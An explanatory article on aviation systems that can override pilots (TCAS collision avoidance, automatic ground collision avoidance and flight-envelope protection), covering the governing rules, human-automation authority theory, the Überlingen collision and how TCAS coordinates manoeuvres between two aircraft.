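# Aviation automation that overrides pilots: TCAS after Überlingen, automatic ground collision avoidance and flight-envelope protection

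## Who has the last word in a cockpit

Automation in an aircraft normally follows the pilot's instructions. An autopilot, for example, flies to the altitude the pilot selects, and the pilot can switch it off at any moment. In a few narrow situations, a rule or the system's design gives the machine priority, so its commands prevail when they conflict with the pilot's. Most experience with this comes from three systems. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues commands to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close to an airliner, and the crew must obey them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter's controls and flies it away from the ground. Flight-envelope protection, built into the flight-control software of many airliners, keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, attitude and load whatever the pilot's inputs.

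All three sit awkwardly with a basic principle of aviation law, that one human being on board has final authority over the flight.

### The pilot in command

The international form of that principle comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO grew out of the Chicago Convention, a treaty that 54 nations drafted in 1944. It became a specialised agency of the United Nations in 1947 and now serves 193 countries. ICAO adopts Standards that member States undertake to follow, and a State that cannot conform must notify ICAO of the difference. It does not license pilots or police airlines. Over the high seas, the rules of the air apply without exception.

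ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2005), Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator, or the owner of a private aircraft, puts in command and makes responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. This pilot has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command" and is responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain remains responsible while the first officer is flying. The pilot in command may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

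American law has the same principle. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the surrounding flight rules as far as needed to meet the emergency, but must explain the deviation in writing if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks for a report. The text in force in June 2026 contains no exception for automation.

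Annex 2 mentions collision avoidance equipment, but nothing in it relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision. ICAO counts manoeuvres that follow the equipment's commands among such actions, so the pilot keeps legal authority even when following a command. The three systems change how much the pilot can do with that authority. TCAS does so by rule, while automatic ground collision avoidance and flight-envelope protection do so by engineering.

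### Deciding and acting

An ordinary autopilot moves the controls to carry out a manoeuvre the pilot has chosen. With TCAS, the system chooses the direction and timing of the manoeuvre, and the pilot flies it. The Flight Safety Foundation illustrates this with an airliner and a Cessna whose pilot is looking down at a chart. A synthetic voice in the airliner calls "Descend, descend". The first officer presses a button to override the autopilot and pitches down by hand, guided by a green rectangle on the display, while the captain informs the controller. The Cessna passes directly overhead. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, instructs crews to disengage the autopilot and follow the command smoothly and promptly.

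Once deciding and acting come apart, there are four arrangements to keep distinct.

The mildest automation gives advice that the pilot may ignore, as TCAS once did. In 1987 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 1,200 hours in scheduled service. Its crews were not obliged to manoeuvre on the system's commands, though according to an FAA booklet on the history and use of TCAS they were permitted to.

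Under mandated obedience, the system selects the manoeuvre and a rule requires the pilot to fly it by hand. TCAS normally works this way today. Changing the wording of a manual is enough to turn advice into mandated obedience, but a crew can still do nothing, respond late or fly the wrong way. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the TCAS command.

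Automatic execution does not require the pilot to act. When Auto GCAS calculates that a crash is imminent, it flies the recovery itself. The pilot can still override it, which means cancelling or overpowering what the automation is doing. How useful the override is depends on whether the pilot is conscious and how quickly he or she can judge the situation.

With a hard limit, the pilot still flies the aircraft but cannot use the controls to exceed that limit. In an Airbus with its protections working, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only as much nose-up response as the software allows. Some other designs use a soft limit, which resists the pilot's input but lets the pilot override it by applying more force.

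"Removing the human" is therefore a loose phrase for three different losses. An airline crew under a TCAS command no longer chooses the maneuver but still flies it. During an automatic recovery, a fighter pilot does neither for a few moments, unless they veto the recovery. An Airbus pilot still chooses and flies maneuvers within the flight-envelope limits but loses some options outside them, including any that might have been useful.

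Any calculation of what TCAS achieves has to include how real pilots respond to its instructions, because they have to carry them out. Auto GCAS acts without waiting for the pilot, so a slow or reluctant pilot cannot delay it. But no sceptical pilot checks its decision first either, so a wrong decision moves the control surfaces unless someone cancels it.

### The three systems

TCAS is a last resort for preventing mid-air collisions when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, and it works independently of ground equipment. ICAO calls this class of equipment the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS). TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns that another aircraft may become a threat but does not command a maneuver. It comes 15 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other. A resolution advisory (RA) commands the pilot to climb,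 descend, level off, or keep or limit a vertical speed, and it comes 15 to 35 seconds before that point. TCAS is designed on the assumption that the pilot will respond to a first climb or descend command within five seconds, which is a third of the available time when the RA comes only 15 seconds ahead. Airlines in the United States began using production units full-time in June 1990.

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, which means flying a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots do this when hard manoeuvring makes them lose consciousness, when they lose track of which way is up, or when they are staring at a target. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company is not a neutral source, since it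 makes the F-16 and helped to develop the system. A better warning would not have been enough, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to one. Auto GCAS waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014, and Lockheed Martin planned to begin fielding it on the F-35 in June 2019.

Envelope protection is meant to prevent loss of control in flight, in which an aircraft leaves the range of conditions where it flies safely and the crew corrects too late or not at all. Airbus lists limits on bank, pitch, high speed, the load a manoeuvre puts on the structure, and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle of attack, the wing stalls. Other functions guard against the aircraft running short of speed and height, adding engine thrust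 automatically if necessary. Unlike TCAS, envelope protection has no countdown, because it is part of how computers process the pilot's inputs throughout the flight.

This became practical with fly-by-wire, in which electrical signals from computers replace the mechanical linkage between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Concorde had an early form, and Airbus introduced the digital version, with protections across all the critical limits, on the A320 in 1988. According to Airbus, the protections survive any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them, so the computers do not always enforce the limits.

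### Who made each decision

A 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people, prompted the search for a collision-avoidance device, and another collision over San Diego in 1978 made it more urgent. The FAA chose TCAS in 1981. After a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made the system mandatory. A law of December 1987 ordered the FAA to require TCAS II, the version that issues resolution advisories, on airliners with more than 30 seats, and set the timetable.

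That left the FAA little room. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the rule that carried out the order, recounts that commenters asked the agency to wait for the end of the airline trials. Most commenters from outside the United States disliked a unilateral American mandate before ICAO had agreed technical standards. The FAA answered that the statute allowed no later date for TCAS II. It also had some evidence from United Airlines, which had flown two equipped aircraft for 2,066 hours and recorded 68 resolution advisories, about one every 30 hours. The agency believed that any fundamental problem would have appeared early in the trials. This was a judgement about whether the equipment was fit for airline service, as 2,000 hours is far too little to measure an effect on mid-air collisions, which are so rare. Congress later moved the deadline from the end of 1991 to the end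 of 1993. Europe's requirement took effect in January 2000, and ICAO made carriage mandatory worldwide from 2003, after a Saudia Boeing 747 and a Kazakh Ilyushin 76 had collided in 1996.

Those decisions all concerned fitting and operating the equipment. The duty to obey it has a separate history, in which ICAO played the larger part. ICAO's 1997 training objectives already advised pilots who receive conflicting instructions from a controller and from TCAS to follow TCAS. The controller may not know that an RA exists and may issue an instruction that contradicts it. Two months after Überlingen, in a letter titled *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), ICAO's Secretary General asked States to include this procedure in their national documents and their airlines' manuals, and to have crews demonstrate it in proficiency checks.

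ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, a chapter of its procedures for flight operations as set out in a conference working paper, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aeroplane. They must follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite sense. Stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over an RA. An earlier paragraph of the same chapter, however, preserves the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in choosing how to avert a collision, which is in some tension with these requirements. The most sensible reading is that TCAS always has priority over the controller, and has priority over the pilot unless the pilot has a specific reason to think that obeying is dangerous.

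National rules differ in how much of that judgement they allow. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* makes the same duties legally binding, with the same exception for the safety of the aircraft, but omits the clause on best judgement. It also ends the controller's responsibility for separating the aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre once the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an RA.

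American guidance is less strict. The FAA's booklet says pilots "should" respond to an RA, but it excuses a crew that has definitely seen the other aircraft and can assure separation by eye. A crew that does not respond is, in effect, taking responsibility for safe separation. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants its own members to have less discretion than the FAA allows. It tells them to always follow the RA, even when they believe they have the intruder in sight. IFALPA's position is stronger, because the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the RA, and ICAO warns that visual impressions of an encounter can mislead, particularly at night.

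The US Air Force was the deciding body for Auto GCAS. Its research laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, drawing on nearly three decades of research. Flight tests on an F-16D began in 2009, and the service then installed the system on its own aircraft. It would lose a pilot and an aircraft if nothing intervened to prevent a crash, but it would lose training and combat effectiveness if the automation interfered with a manoeuvre that was going well. It therefore had good reason to care about nuisance activations (automatic manoeuvres when no collision was about to happen) as well as crashes.

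Envelope protection began as a manufacturer's design choice. Airbus built the limits into the A320's flight-control computers, and aviation authorities certified the aircraft with them. Certification is a real check, but the authority decides a different question from the one Congress and ICAO took up. It judges whether a particular design is safe enough to fly, not whether every airliner should restrain its pilot in the same way. Airbus made the protections standard on its later programmes. Boeing's 777 and 787, Embraer's E-Jets and the Sukhoi Superjet also have envelope protection, and it was up to each manufacturer to propose how strongly the system should resist a pilot who tries to exceed the limits.

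## Theory: what must be true for the machine to deserve priority

Congress, ICAO, the US Air Force and Airbus each dealt with one system at a time. Engineers and psychologists have looked for a general answer to when a machine's decision should prevail over a person's. At first they mostly described how much a machine decides. Later they used probability to study how much it should decide, which requires estimating how often the machine and the human are each wrong.

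### Levels and stages

The usual starting point is a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In a later simplified form, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The human does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
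5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the human.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

The important step is from level 5, where nothing happens without the pilot's consent, to level 6, where doing nothing in effect counts as consent. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, treats this as the point where the human stops being the final authority. He puts TCAS at level 4 and Auto GCAS at level 6. The Auto GCAS he had in mind, described in a 1999 magazine article, first gave a "pull-up" warning and took control only if the pilot did not respond.

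TCAS fits the scale badly. Inagaki chose level 4 because pilots at the time could disregard an advisory they were certain was wrong. ICAO's procedure now leaves them little such discretion, so level 4 no longer describes the rule, though it still describes the equipment. The scale has no level at which the computer chooses and the human must carry out the choice. A hard limit has no obvious place on the scale either, because the software only cuts short a manoeuvre that the pilot has chosen.

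*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) avoids much of this difficulty by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. When pilots must obey TCAS, it is highly automated in the first three stages and hardly at all in the fourth, while Auto GCAS is highly automated in all four.

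Separating the stages also shows where a machine could help without taking over a decision. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when its ground proximity warning sounded. The pilot pulled up at once and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes the crew had extended to descend faster stayed out, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the brakes could have prevented the crash. It is hard to think of a reason to want maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so retracting them would have supported the pilot's decision to climb.

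The levels of automation are useful for describing a design, but they are weak evidence for choosing one. A US National Research Council committee advising on air traffic control favoured heavy automation of acquiring and analysing information but wanted controllers to keep most of the decisions. In a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant, Inagaki and two colleagues found that level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 the lightest mental workload, so no one level was best even for that task. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how such models apply to real operations, agree with another critic that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what operators actually do.

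### The human-centred case

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, thought the human should keep the final say, and his *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) set out a concept and guidelines for designing aircraft this way. As Inagaki summarises the principle, the human operator must remain the final authority over the automation, and only the human may decide when a task passes between them.

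The argument draws on experience with highly automated aircraft. In a later book, Billings traced the main problems to the automation's complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Coupling means that a change in one part affects others, and opacity means that the crew cannot easily see what the system is doing.

An incident on a Boeing 747 near San Francisco in 1985 shows why opacity matters. One engine failed at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot lowered the left wing to counter the resulting yaw. This masked the problem from the pilots, who were concentrating on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

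At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He pushed the nose down to land, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise it. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

Accidents like these show what can go wrong when people and automation work together, but they are a selected sample that leaves out the flights on which automation corrected a human mistake. The pilots were also entitled to disconnect the autopilots involved, but that authority did not help a crew that misunderstood the machine. These accidents are therefore better evidence for making automation understandable than for always letting the pilot overrule it.

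### When there is too little time

Inagaki thinks that whether the pilot or the machine should have authority is a quantitative question, and that the answer can change within seconds. His main example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a speed called V1 the pilot should abandon the take-off, and from V1 onward the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and start braking or carry on. *Rejected Takeoff*, an article in the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, explains that a decision to stop also becomes riskier the closer the aircraft is to V1.

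In Inagaki's model, the engine sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure, or can hesitate because the evidence is unclear. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that vary with the circumstances. Inagaki calculated the expected loss, given an alert, for different ways of assigning the decision.

Inagaki concluded in a 2000 paper that the decision to abort a takeoff after an apparent engine failure should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the answer depends on the situation. Inagaki proved this for a model, so it holds only as far as the model's assumptions do. The computer does not need to understand engine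 failures better than a pilot, because near V1 a few moments of indecision can do more harm than the computer's errors.

Inagaki also considered leaving the pilot in charge and improving the display. An "engine failure" message means abort the takeoff if the aircraft is below V1 and continue if it is above, so the pilot has to interpret the message under pressure. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. In experiments Inagaki ran with two colleagues, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between human and computer.

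### Warning, acting and forbidding

A computer that detects danger correctly can either warn the human or act itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared these options using examples from driving. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. Let *d* be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the chance that it recognises the driver's inaction, and *r* the chance that a warning makes the driver brake in time. If errors in the two recognition tasks are independent, a warning prevents the accident with probability *dnr* and automatic braking with probability *dn*. Because *r* cannot exceed 1, a warning never does better than automatic braking, and it does worse whenever drivers ignore some warnings or respond too late.

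False alarms are equally likely in both designs because both rely on the same computer judgement. But a false warning is annoying and erodes trust, while false braking might cause the car behind to hit this one. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise this difference but do not quantify it, so their equations show that automatic action prevents more accidents, but not that it does more good than harm overall.

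They also point out that a computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. A later warning leaves the driver less time to respond, but an automatic system can wait longer because it doesn't need to allow for the driver's response time. By the same reasoning, a system like Auto GCAS, which acts at the last instant, is preferable to an earlier warning that a pilot might judge premature.

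Another example is a driver who begins to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. A hard limit stops the lane change, while a soft limit stiffens the steering but lets the driver override it. The hard limit prevents the most accidents if the driver sometimes overrides correct interventions. But when the computer is wrong, the hard limit blocks a safe lane change that the soft limit would allow.

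In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, people readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about a hard limit on changing lanes. The simulated computer made no errors, so fear of actual mistakes does not obviously explain those reservations. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike being forbidden to do what they want. Drivers in a simulator are only indirect evidence about pilots, but if pilots react similarly, they should accept Auto GCAS more easily than hard envelope limits.

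### A simple inequality

A comparison of human and machine has to include the consequences of their decisions. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between them by expected value, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are. A similar but simpler inequality compares always carrying out the commanded manoeuvre after a collision alarm with letting the human decide.

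| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the alarm is real | 0.01 |
| *m* | Chance of averting a real collision if the machine has priority | 0.98 |
| *h* | Chance of averting it if the human decides | 0.70 |
| *L* | Loss in a collision | 1,000 |
| *c* | Loss from an unneeded manoeuvre | 1 or 5 |
| *f* | Share of false alarms that the human would rightly reject | 0.9 |

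With machine priority, the expected loss per alarm is *q*(1 − *m*)*L* from collisions plus (1 − *q*)*c* from unneeded manoeuvres. If the human decides, it is *q*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*c*, because the human makes more fatal mistakes but flies fewer unneeded manoeuvres. Subtracting one from the other shows that machine priority is better when

*q*(*m* − *h*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*fc*.

The left side is the value of the extra collisions averted, and the right side is the harm from the false alarms that a human would have rejected.

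With the invented numbers, the left side is 0.01 × 0.28 × 1,000 = 2.8. If *c*, the harm from an unneeded manoeuvre, is 1, the right side is 0.99 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.89, and the machine should have priority even though 99 alarms in 100 are false. If *c* is 5, the right side is 4.46, and the human should decide. The two sides are equal when *c* is about 3.1. Even with *c* at 5, the machine should have priority if more than about 1.6 percent of its alarms are real, instead of 1 percent. Modest changes in how often rare events occur can therefore reverse the answer, and those frequencies are the hardest to measure.

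The pilot's claim to priority depends on being able to tell true alarms from false ones. With *c* at 5, carrying out every manoeuvre still gains 4.85 units per alarm over ignoring every alarm. The pilot in the example gains more, about 6.5, by rejecting most false alarms while still averting most real collisions. A pilot who rejected half of all alarms at random would gain only about 2.4. In this calculation, independence has no value without the ability to tell alarms apart, and a pilot with two seconds and no view of the threat may have very little of that ability.

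Each term needs its own evidence. Simulations or flight tests can estimate *m*, while records of pilots' responses help estimate *h* and *f*. Service experience gives some idea of *q*. Estimating *c* is harder because the harm might include injured passengers or a spoiled combat manoeuvre. For TCAS, *m* also depends on how well pilots fly the commands.

### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality treats each aircraft separately, but TCAS coordinates its commands when both aircraft carry it. If one pilot does the opposite of what TCAS commands, that can make the other crew's correct manoeuvre dangerous. The chance *h* then depends on both crews, and one may be harmed by the other's judgement.

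It also treats errors as random. Aircraft of the same type run the same software, so a design fault can be present in all of them, whereas pilots rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. A high average value of *m* can hide a fault that makes the machine wrong every time a particular condition occurs. Inagaki and Sheridan's independence assumption has a similar weakness if one faulty sensor feeds both of the computer's judgements.

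People also change in response to the machine. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes can expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Research that Inagaki reviews links constant high automation to weaker manual skill, poorer vigilance and loss of situational awareness. If giving the machine priority lowers *h* over time, a later calculation will favour the machine more strongly, partly because of the earlier decision. The lost skill matters most when the machine fails or gives no alarm.

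The inequality does not account for responsibility. The human-centred objection is that whoever is responsible for a flight must also have authority over it. Otherwise a pilot could be held responsible for a manoeuvre that he or she neither chose nor could prevent, which would be unfair even if expected losses were lower.

Inagaki replies that formal authority is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. He quotes the engineer William Rouse's observation that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an automatic aid could probably do the task without it. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it may be unwise to hold operators responsible merely because they had full formal authority, if they had too little time to decide and act. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), Inagaki proposes that operators could approve automatic life-saving actions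 beforehand, so that they exercise their authority while they still have time to think. He also describes an extra level of automation, between 6 and 7, at which the machine announces what it is about to do as it acts, to make its intervention less surprising.

Advance approval makes sense for a fighter pilot who knows when Auto GCAS will act and would want it to act if he or she were unconscious. It is weaker consent for an airline pilot whose employer chose the aircraft and whose licence depends on following the procedures. Advance approval also covers only the behaviour the pilot expected. A pilot who agrees to an automatic pull-up near the ground has not obviously agreed to one that a faulty sensor triggers at altitude. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the machine take authority in an emergency but allowing the human to seize it back. This requires the human to have enough time to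 recognise that the machine is wrong.

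## How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre and why it needs both crews to obey

An airline crew has very little time to judge whether a TCAS command is wrong. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers have exchanged messages about which one should climb and which should descend, but each crew sees only its own command.

### From radio replies to a countdown

TCAS detects other aircraft through their transponders, the radio sets that answer air traffic control radar. It transmits an interrogation at 1030 MHz, and nearby transponders reply at 1090 MHz. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay and finds its bearing with a directional antenna. The reply also includes the altitude from the other aircraft's altimeter.

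A modern Mode S transponder broadcasts a unique address every second. TCAS can therefore interrogate each aircraft separately, once every five seconds at long range and once a second when the aircraft is closer. Older transponders all reply to the same interrogation, and their replies can overlap. To reduce this overlap, TCAS uses a method the FAA's booklet calls whisper-shout. It starts with a weak interrogation that only some transponders detect, then sends stronger ones, each preceded by a pulse that silences most of the transponders that have just replied.

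TCAS uses successive replies to work out how fast the distance between the two aircraft is shrinking. It divides the distance by this closing speed to get tau, the approximate time until the closest point of approach, when the aircraft are nearest each other. A similar division gives the time until they are at the same altitude. Time is a better measure of danger than distance because a gap of five nautical miles closes in 20 seconds at a closing speed of 900 knots, but in six minutes at 50 knots.

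*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reproduces the data stored in the TCAS computer of one of the aircraft that collided at Überlingen. The two aircraft were closing at about a fifth of a nautical mile per second. The traffic advisories came when they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, roughly 49 seconds before they would meet, and the resolution advisories came at 7.11 nautical miles, roughly 35 seconds before.

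Those times match the thresholds for high altitude. Lower down, TCAS waits longer before it alerts the crew:

| Altitude of own aircraft (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds) | RA (seconds) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
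| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 |

A longer threshold gives more protection but also more unnecessary alerts, which would be a particular nuisance near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together.

Tau alone would miss some dangerous encounters. Two aircraft on nearly parallel courses can drift together so slowly that the calculated time never falls below the threshold, so TCAS also alerts the crew at a fixed minimum distance, between 0.2 and 1.1 nautical miles for an RA. Similarly, TCAS uses fixed limits on altitude difference when the vertical closing speed is low. But a filter suppresses the RA if the aircraft are going to pass well to one side of each other.

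Normally the traffic advisory comes first. It prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a resolution advisory (RA), but they must not manoeuvre in response to it alone. If the intruder's transponder does not report altitude, TCAS gives only a traffic advisory, and gives it later, at the threshold for an RA.

TCAS does all of this by extrapolating from how the aircraft are moving now. It takes no account of controllers' clearances, the pilots' intentions or the route in the flight management computer, according to guidance in IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022). (EUROCONTROL coordinates air traffic management in Europe.) Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is 1,400 feet below another. At that rate it would reach the other's altitude in 28 seconds, which can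 be enough to trigger an RA even if its autopilot is about to level it off 1,000 feet below. The FAA attributes a significant number of unnecessary RAs to such high vertical speeds. Here the pilot has information that TCAS lacks, but only about what the autopilot is supposed to do.

### Choosing a direction and a rate

Once TCAS classes an intruder as a threat, it projects the intruder's path to the closest point of approach. It then calculates where its own aircraft would be by that time if the pilot climbed or descended. TCAS normally chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. But it avoids crossing the intruder's altitude if it can get the separation in the table without doing so, even when crossing would give more. At Überlingen the aircraft were level and about 50 feet apart in altitude. This small difference determined the choice, and TCAS commanded the lower aircraft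 to descend.

In the second step, TCAS chooses how strong the command should be, picking the one that changes the flight path least while still giving the required separation. The pilot may only have to keep the present vertical speed or not exceed a stated one. A full climb or descend command normally requires 1,500 feet per minute.

TCAS calculates these projections using a standard pilot response, which begins within 5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft vertically at about 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the command, it uses a response that begins within 2.5 seconds at about 0.35 g.

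In the standard response, the pilot reacts within five seconds, and an aircraft that starts level then takes about three seconds to build up to 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). With 35 seconds' warning, it moves about 710 feet by the closest point of approach. With 15 seconds' warning, it moves about 210 feet, or only about 85 feet if the pilot takes ten seconds to react. At low altitude, a crew that pauses to discuss the command can therefore lose most of its benefit, even if they eventually obey it.

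The assumption about the pilot has also shaped which commands TCAS gives. Earlier software could tell a descending crew to climb when two aircraft were converging vertically. Pilots did not follow most of these commands, according to the FAA, and controllers found them disruptive when pilots did. If two equipped aircraft in this situation are still well apart in altitude, Version 7, the software in both aircraft at Überlingen, first tells them to limit their vertical speeds and gives a stronger command only if that does not work. This design is sensible because even an ideal manoeuvre is of little use if pilots tend to reject it.

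On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the RA, which makes the response less dependent on the pilot's reactions. The crew must monitor the manoeuvre and fly it by hand if the autopilot does not hold the commanded vertical speed. On other aircraft TCAS is not connected to the autopilot.

### How two aircraft get opposite commands

Two TCAS computers calculating separately could both select a climb. To prevent this, each aircraft sends the other a message over the Mode S link once a second for as long as the resolution advisory (RA) lasts. If one aircraft's TCAS selects a climb, its message restricts the other's TCAS to downward commands.

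Usually one computer identifies the threat slightly before the other. It picks a direction from the geometry and sends its message, and the second computer picks the opposite direction. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher Mode S address changes its choice. This rule breaks the tie without negotiation, although the address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb.

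The messages coordinate the direction of each manoeuvre but not its strength. If the first command does not produce enough separation, TCAS may increase the commanded rate of climb or descent from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute. The BFU points out that each computer does this separately, so the two crews may hear "increase" at different times.

TCAS also weakens a command if the aircraft have reached the required vertical separation but are still approaching each other horizontally. "Climb", for example, becomes an instruction not to descend. This limits how far the aircraft strays from its cleared altitude. After the closest point of approach, a voice announces "clear of conflict" and the crew returns to its clearance.

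### When TCAS can change its mind

A stronger command is no help if the original direction has become the wrong one, for example because the other aircraft is climbing when it should be descending. Version 7 can then issue a reversal, such as "climb, climb now" to a crew that it previously told to descend. The BFU lists four conditions for one:

1. The predicted vertical distance at the closest point of approach must be greater in the new direction than in the old one, and greater than 100 feet.
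2. The aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction.
3. At least 9 seconds must have passed since the first RA.
4. At least 4 seconds must remain before the calculated collision.

These conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews lose trust in TCAS. The worry was reasonable, since pilots who hear "descend" and then "climb" within a few seconds may start to doubt both. For the same reason, a pair of equipped aircraft can receive only one reversal due to a change in geometry.

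But the second condition is hard to meet in one of the situations where a reversal matters most. If one crew obeys and the other does the opposite, both aircraft may climb or descend together at nearly the same altitude and never get 100 feet apart. This happened at Überlingen, where TCAS issued no reversal. In version 7, a safeguard meant to keep pilots following TCAS instructions therefore made the system less able to cope when one of them didn't. Version 7.1 added logic to recognise such vertical chases, and EUROCONTROL's guide lists it and the newer ACAS X as the only collision avoidance systems that Europe now mandates.

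### Why obedience is a coordination problem

Consider two aircraft, A and B, level at the same altitude above 20,000 feet. With 35 seconds to go, TCAS commands A to climb and B to descend. Each crew makes a manoeuvre of standard size, in one direction or the other, and for simplicity no later command changes it. Their vertical separation at the closest point of approach is then roughly as follows:

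| | B obeys and descends | B climbs instead |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys and climbs** | 1,420 feet | 0 feet |
| **A descends instead** | 0 feet | 1,420 feet |

Whether it is safer to climb or descend depends on what the other aircraft does. A can avoid B by descending, provided that B climbs. When both crews disobey, the aircraft avoid each other here only because they began at the same altitude. If A had started higher, as an aircraft told to climb normally does, the two would have to pass through each other's altitude.

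Suppose crew A thinks crew B will obey with probability *p* and otherwise do the opposite. The aircraft will then separate with probability *p* if A obeys, and 1 − *p* if A does the opposite. So A should obey whenever *p* is more than one half, even if it doesn't particularly trust the computer's choice. Requiring every crew to obey raises *p* and so gives each crew a better reason to obey, while leaving crews free to decide would lower *p* and weaken that reason.

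In this example, ignoring the command and staying level is less harmful than doing the opposite. If A stays level while B obeys, they are still about 710 feet apart. German guidance in force at the time of Überlingen allowed a pilot who could see the traffic to decide that no deviation was needed. But it said that a pilot who did not follow an RA should never manoeuvre the other way, since TCAS might be coordinating with the other aircraft without the pilot's knowledge. Staying level is still a poor choice because it loses half the separation. IATA and EUROCONTROL warn that a crew that does not respond endangers the other aircraft as well as its own.

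The BFU concluded that the only acceptable response to an RA was to follow it without delay and report the manoeuvre to the controller. It considered that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide rely on it. It accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but thought that in practice the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

The argument from coordination is the stronger of the two. It holds even when a pilot's judgement is as good as the machine's, since two good judgements made separately can still conflict. But it applies only when both aircraft have working TCAS. If the intruder has only a transponder, there is no coordinated plan to disrupt, and the case for obedience depends on TCAS having better information than the pilot. It usually does about the other aircraft's distance and vertical movement, especially at night, but it has no information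 about some other things.

### What TCAS misses

TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. It also cannot correct a wrong altitude report, so a faulty altimeter in the other aircraft may lead it to pick the wrong direction. It commands only vertical manoeuvres, even when a turn might be a better escape.

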